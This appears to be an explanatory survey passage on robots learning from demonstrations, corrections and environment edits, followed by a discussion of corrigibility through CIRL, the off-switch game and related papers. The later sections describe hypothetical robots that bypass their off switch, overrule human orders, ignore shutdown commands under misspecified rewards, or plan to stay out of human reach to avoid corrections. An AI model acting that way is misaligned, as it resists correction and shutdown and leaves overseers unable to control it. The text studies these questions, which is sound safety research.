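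Two further comparisons tested whether robots learn worse without a list of features. In one, ten simulated people each gave a demonstration followed by 19 corrections. When the robot had all the relevant features, the neural network did no better than methods that learn feature weights, and sometimes worse. When one feature was missing, the network did better on the laptop and cup-angle tasks. The second comparison used rankings, and its results followed the same pattern. When a feature was missing, a method that relied on the list got worse as people ranked more trajectories, because it attributed their choices to the features it had.

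#### Fifteen people

For the user study, Mehta and Losey divided 15 people into three groups of five. One group taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, another to keep away from the person, and the third to scoop with a cup and pour. Each person taught their task with four algorithms and gave each algorithm six pieces of feedback. The unified method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Behaviour cloning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning each received six demonstrations, and a method developed for Atari games received two demonstrations and four rankings.

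The choice of algorithm significantly affected regret (F(3, 12) = 6.942, p < 0.05). The unified method had lower regret than all three alternatives on the task of keeping away from the person. On the other two tasks, it beat the adversarial and Atari methods but was not significantly better than behaviour cloning. People thought it learned better than the others, but they didn't find it significantly easier to give feedback to, and they showed no significant preference for giving several kinds of feedback. They waited over 15 minutes for the adversarial and Atari methods, compared with about 10 for the others, which may have lowered the ratings of the two slower methods.

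This study can't show how much the corrections contributed, because each algorithm learns differently and only the unified method received all three kinds of feedback. The most relevant result for choosing between demonstrations and corrections is in a footnote. With behaviour cloning and the adversarial method, people could correct part of the robot's motion instead of demonstrating the whole task again, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from what they wanted that they chose to keep demonstrating.

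### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Demonstrations and corrections can both leave it unclear which feature the person cares about, because moving the arm away from a laptop also changes other features, such as the arm's distance from a nearby cup. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the robot instead repeats the same motion while the person changes the scene until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must be what mattered.

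The researchers, Isaac Ngui, Courtney McBeth and Nancy Amato, collected these edits in extended reality, where a person can move virtual objects or swap a full cup for an empty one. They compared three neural networks with the feature-trace method from the previous section. One, the relational model, took measurements such as the gripper's position relative to each object as input. The other two, called graph models, themselves inferred the relations between objects.

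When the task was only to avoid a laptop, all four models could learn from traces in which the arm moved. Only the relational model learned a similar feature when the laptop moved instead. The original feature-trace model learned little from those traces, and the graph models made the robot avoid too large an area.

In a harder test, a cup sat beside the laptop, but the robot didn't need to avoid the cup. None of the models could identify the relevant object from the arm's movements, and all of them learned to avoid the area around both. When the person moved the laptop away instead, the relational model learned a feature close to the correct one.

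In a third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The original model couldn't represent this because its input didn't include whether the cup was open. The graph models had almost no error for the closed cup. But this test used arm movements, so it is evidence for giving the network more information about objects, not for environment edits.

The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet tested the method on other people. Moving the laptop is also a strange way to ask the robot to go around it, since the person may want the laptop where it was. Environment edits are probably most useful as an occasional follow-up question when it's unclear which of several objects a correction was about.

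### How people fare with each method

A short search found no study that compared teaching the same task by demonstrations alone and by corrections alone on accuracy, time, effort and user preference. Most available user studies either combine the two or compare different ways of giving demonstrations.

*Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021) comes closest to a direct comparison. People taught a robot to pick up and place an object quickly, first demonstrating the motion by hand and then correcting it. In one of the two trials, the demonstration itself had to be fast. The fastest demonstration took 3.9 seconds, and most people needed more than 5. After corrections, the robot took 3.4 seconds on average and 2.2 at best, so the corrections taught it to move faster than people could guide it.

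The demonstration still mattered, because people who gave a faster one tended to spend less time on corrections afterwards. Participants had no clear overall preference between the two trials. Some found it easier to correct the path first and increase the speed later, since they were less likely to change one accidentally while correcting the other. The study was preliminary, and it can't show how well demonstrations or corrections would work alone because both trials combined them.

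Studies of demonstrations suggest that much of the effort comes from moving the robot. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods*, Maric, Zoric and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to demonstrate drawing a simple pattern. Drawing it themselves with a tracked marker was about eight times faster than guiding the arm, and they reported half the workload. But people can't always demonstrate with their own hand, because the robot may not be able to copy the movement.

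Other ways of controlling the arm can be even harder than guiding it by hand. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice to guide the arm by hand than to control it with a virtual-reality system or a SpaceMouse (p = 0.038). Hand guidance also produced the best training data for opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but not for a task that required strong contact force. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) likewise favours hand guidance for precise tasks where the person can safely reach the arm. For long tasks such as wrapping a cable, success also depended on how well people planned the robot's whole motion. People making corrections can skip some of this planning if the robot already has a reasonable plan.

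Corrections can be tiring too, especially long ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared two groups of 12 people. One group guided the robot arm by hand to correct its behaviour, and the other chose between trajectories. The first group rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, and the second rated it at 3.8 (p = 0.002). For someone with limited strength or reach, answering questions without touching the robot may be a better alternative to demonstrations than making corrections.

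A direct comparison would need to vary the quality of the robot's initial plan. If the plan is nearly correct, one push may be enough, while a demonstration would require the person to repeat everything the robot already does well. If the plan is useless, the person may have to correct every part of it and could finish sooner by demonstrating the task. The comparison should also count the time people spend watching the robot before they push it, because a short correction can follow a long wait.

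## Are pushable robots a good model of correctable AI?

When a coffee-carrying arm gives way to a push and then lowers its path, it does on a small scale what AI safety researchers would like much more capable systems to do. They call such systems corrigible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and others, which defines a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the default incentives rational agents have to resist one.

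The arm yields because its controller is compliant, and it learns because it updates its weights. An engineer can build either property without the other.

| | Keeps its objective | Changes its objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yields to the push | Arm under plain impedance control | Learning arm in the cup papers |
| Holds its position | Stiff factory arm | Stiff arm with a force sensor that updates its weights |

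A stiff arm can learn because the deformation formula uses the person's force, not the distance the arm moved. If the spring in the impedance control example were twenty times stiffer, a person would need 400 newtons to hold the cup 10 centimetres low, which few people could manage. But a push of 20 newtons would still change the weights as it did with the softer spring.

The arm is a useful model of how a machine can learn from correction, but a much weaker model of why a machine would allow correction, because the arm's objective has no influence on whether it yields to a push.

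### A game with one shared reward

Losey and colleagues name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, as the most general form of their problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the weights θ. The robot always aims to serve the person's reward, so it doesn't adopt their desires as its own. If it learns from someone's morning routine that they want coffee, it should fetch them a cup rather than start wanting coffee itself.

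The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot, even if that means giving up some reward at first. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this would conclude only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot concludes that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

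Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach this way. Someone who knows that the arm learns might push the cup lower than they want it, to teach the arm. An arm that assumes the push shows exactly where they want the cup would learn too strong a preference for keeping it low.

Solving the full game is hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the assumption that the person is rational. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) still consider the general solution too slow for a robot to compute while it works.

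### A reason to keep the off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same idea to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. Given a possible action, the robot has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

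Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average. The robot gains from waiting because the person knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

If the person errs with probability ε, waiting is worth

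0.6(1 − ε) − 0.4ε = 0.6 − ε,

which is better than acting only if ε is below 0.4. Someone who decided by flipping a coin would have an ε of 0.5, so waiting for them would be worth only 0.1.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also reduces the game to the probability that the action is right and the probability that the person judges rationally. The next table shows how the two interact when the action is worth +1 or −1.

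| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 − ε | ε < 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 − ε | ε < 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 − ε | ε < 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − ε | never |

A noisily rational person with β = 1, choosing between outcomes worth 1 and 0, picks the worse one about 27 per cent of the time. Only the robot in the first row would wait for this person. The last row is a case of a general result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who prove that a robot that is certain of the person's reward has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

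In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so making it as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Objections and replies

A robot that always obeys can also do worse than one that sometimes refuses. Suppose a person says three times whether they want the cup high or low, and each order is right with probability 0.73. A robot that obeys the third order does the right thing 73 per cent of the time, while one that follows the majority does so 82 per cent of the time. The second robot has to overrule the third order in about 20 per cent of cases, and it is wrong in about a quarter of those.

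In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove more generally that, over a series of independent decisions, a robot that acts on the average of its belief about the weights does at least as well as an obedient robot, and better unless the person is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

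The proof assumes the robot has the right model. Suppose the arm can carry the cup along a low, middle or high path, and the paths differ only in height. If the robot scores each path by a weighted sum of its features, no weight on height makes the middle path better than both others. If the person wants the middle path, a robot that acts on its estimate can keep refusing, however often they ask. Milli and colleagues found that missing features make a robot less obedient than it should be.

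*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which an error in the programmed reward function removes a robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. For example, suppose a robot is 99 per cent sure that its action is good and assumes that people err one time in ten. When someone tells it to stop, its confidence falls only to about 92 per cent, so it still favours the action. If a programmer has left out every objective under which the action is harmful, the robot's confidence starts at 100 per cent and no number of commands can lower it.

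*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may also have reason to bypass a person who reasons perfectly but can't see everything. For instance, an arm's camera might show a wet patch behind a box, while the person sees only an empty space for the cup.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result applies to a robot that already tries to maximise the person's reward, and that building such a robot is an unsolved problem.

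Milli and colleagues argue that because a robot may be missing features, designers should err on the side of obedience. In their model, giving the robot extra, irrelevant features makes it more obedient, and it still does better than a robot that always obeys. They also propose a way to detect missing features. A robot that chooses the weights that make the person's orders most probable, with no prior, should nearly always follow the first order. If it wouldn't, it is probably missing a feature and should defer.

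Carey responds by looking for guarantees that depend on fewer assumptions, for example by using one small, verified module to make the system follow shutdown commands. Other researchers try to avoid relying on uncertainty at all. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several goals so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between futures of different lengths, which therefore gains nothing by postponing shutdown. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, this approach can reduce performance and still doesn't ensure corrigibility.

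### When a robot misreads the correction

A robot that never resists can still be impossible to correct if it misreads what people do. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the finished shape needs two more. Shape A requires the next block to go at the side, while Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

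Suppose the robot gives shape A a probability of 0.25 and assumes that people place blocks as if they were working alone. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the probability of A rises only to 0.4. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and also completed B. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, the person has no move that leads to A.

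Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses each block partly to inform it. The robot then takes a block at the side to mean A, because someone who wanted B would have put a block on top to avoid a misunderstanding. However, someone who wants B but isn't thinking about the robot might start at the side and get A. The researchers acknowledge that others have worried about results being this sensitive to how the robot models the person, but argue that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

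### Why the arm gives way

The arm in the cup papers keeps one best estimate of the weights and plans as if nobody will push it. In the off-switch game, it would be the robot in the last row of the table, which has no reason to wait for a person who sometimes makes mistakes. For this reason, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) warns against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. The arm still yields when pushed, because the spring and damper respond to force from any source.

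This is an advantage if the weights are badly wrong. The controller resembles the small module Carey has in mind, because engineers can test it separately and it gives way regardless of what the robot has learned. A robot that defers because it is uncertain needs a good model of the person, including how often they make mistakes. But the controller guarantees only that the person can move the arm. Once they let go, the arm follows whatever plan scores best under its weights.

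The arm's learning is less dependable. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the most probable weights under a prior, as the arm does, may not follow even its first order. The arm plans as though it were certain of its estimated weights, but its learning rate is fixed, so it never becomes harder to teach. Repeated pushes can therefore eventually overcome a wrong starting estimate if the robot has the right features.

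### Could planning ahead make an arm avoid pushes?

The robot arms in the cup experiments did not plan for future pushes, so they had no reason to avoid them. The rest of this section is analysis rather than a finding from the paper.

The reward in the cup papers penalises human effort, so a robot that did plan for pushes would expect each one to lower its reward. It could reduce this penalty by carrying the cup as the person wants, but also by carrying it where they can't reach.

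Suppose the robot's planned height has a 0.6 probability of being right, which is worth +1, and a 0.4 probability of being wrong, which is worth −1. If the path is within reach, the person corrects a wrong height, and the effort subtracts c from the value, so the path is worth 0.6 + 0.4(1 − c) = 1 − 0.4c. A path out of reach is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The robot prefers to stay out of reach only if c is greater than 2, which is when the effort of a push outweighs its benefit to the person. If the robot's estimates are right, planning ahead gives it no reason to avoid corrections that are worth making.

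The designer could easily get these numbers wrong. If a push makes the person 0.5 worse off but the designer sets the penalty at 3, the robot values the path within reach at −0.2 and chooses the other one, and the person loses 0.6 on average. Watching people push could reveal the mistake, since they would have little reason to push if it made them 3 worse off. But the robot would have to learn the size of the penalty, which is fixed in the cup papers.

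Overconfidence can have the same effect if people sometimes push when nothing is wrong. Suppose they do this one time in ten, which takes effort but doesn't change the result. A robot that is 60 per cent sure of its height would stay out of reach if c were above 1.74, while one that is 99 per cent sure would do so if c were above 0.18. Staying out of reach saves people effort if the robot's confidence is justified, but otherwise it prevents the pushes that would have exposed the error.

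A designer could require the arm to stay soft and within reach, whatever its objective. The existing arm avoids the problem more simply because it doesn't consider future pushes when it plans its motion. But this also means it never pauses to give the person a chance to object.

### Differences between an arm and other AI systems

*Corrigibility Transformation* cites a requirement from Carey and Everitt (2023) that a system keep people informed enough to request shutdown when it would help. The robot arm keeps the person at the table informed because they can see and feel what it is doing. An AI system that writes software or gives advice may cause harm that nobody notices for months, so nobody knows to correct it. Carey and Everitt also require that shutdown cause no harm, which is difficult even for an arm if, for example, it is holding a full cup over a laptop.

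The arm's objective had only two or three features, all known to the engineer. Milli and colleagues' advice to add more features is hard to apply to a large neural network when nobody can say which ones it already uses.

Experiments with the cup-carrying arm can't test some parts of corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates shutdown from wider requirements, such as not deceiving people and repairing broken safety measures. The arm can't plan a deception or repair its own controller, so its good behaviour isn't evidence about systems that can.

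A person can move the robot arm by force because an engineer designed it to give way when pushed. Someone correcting a program on a remote computer can only send it a command or ask an operator to stop it. A command works only if the program carries it out, and stopping the program from outside works only if the operator still controls the computer.
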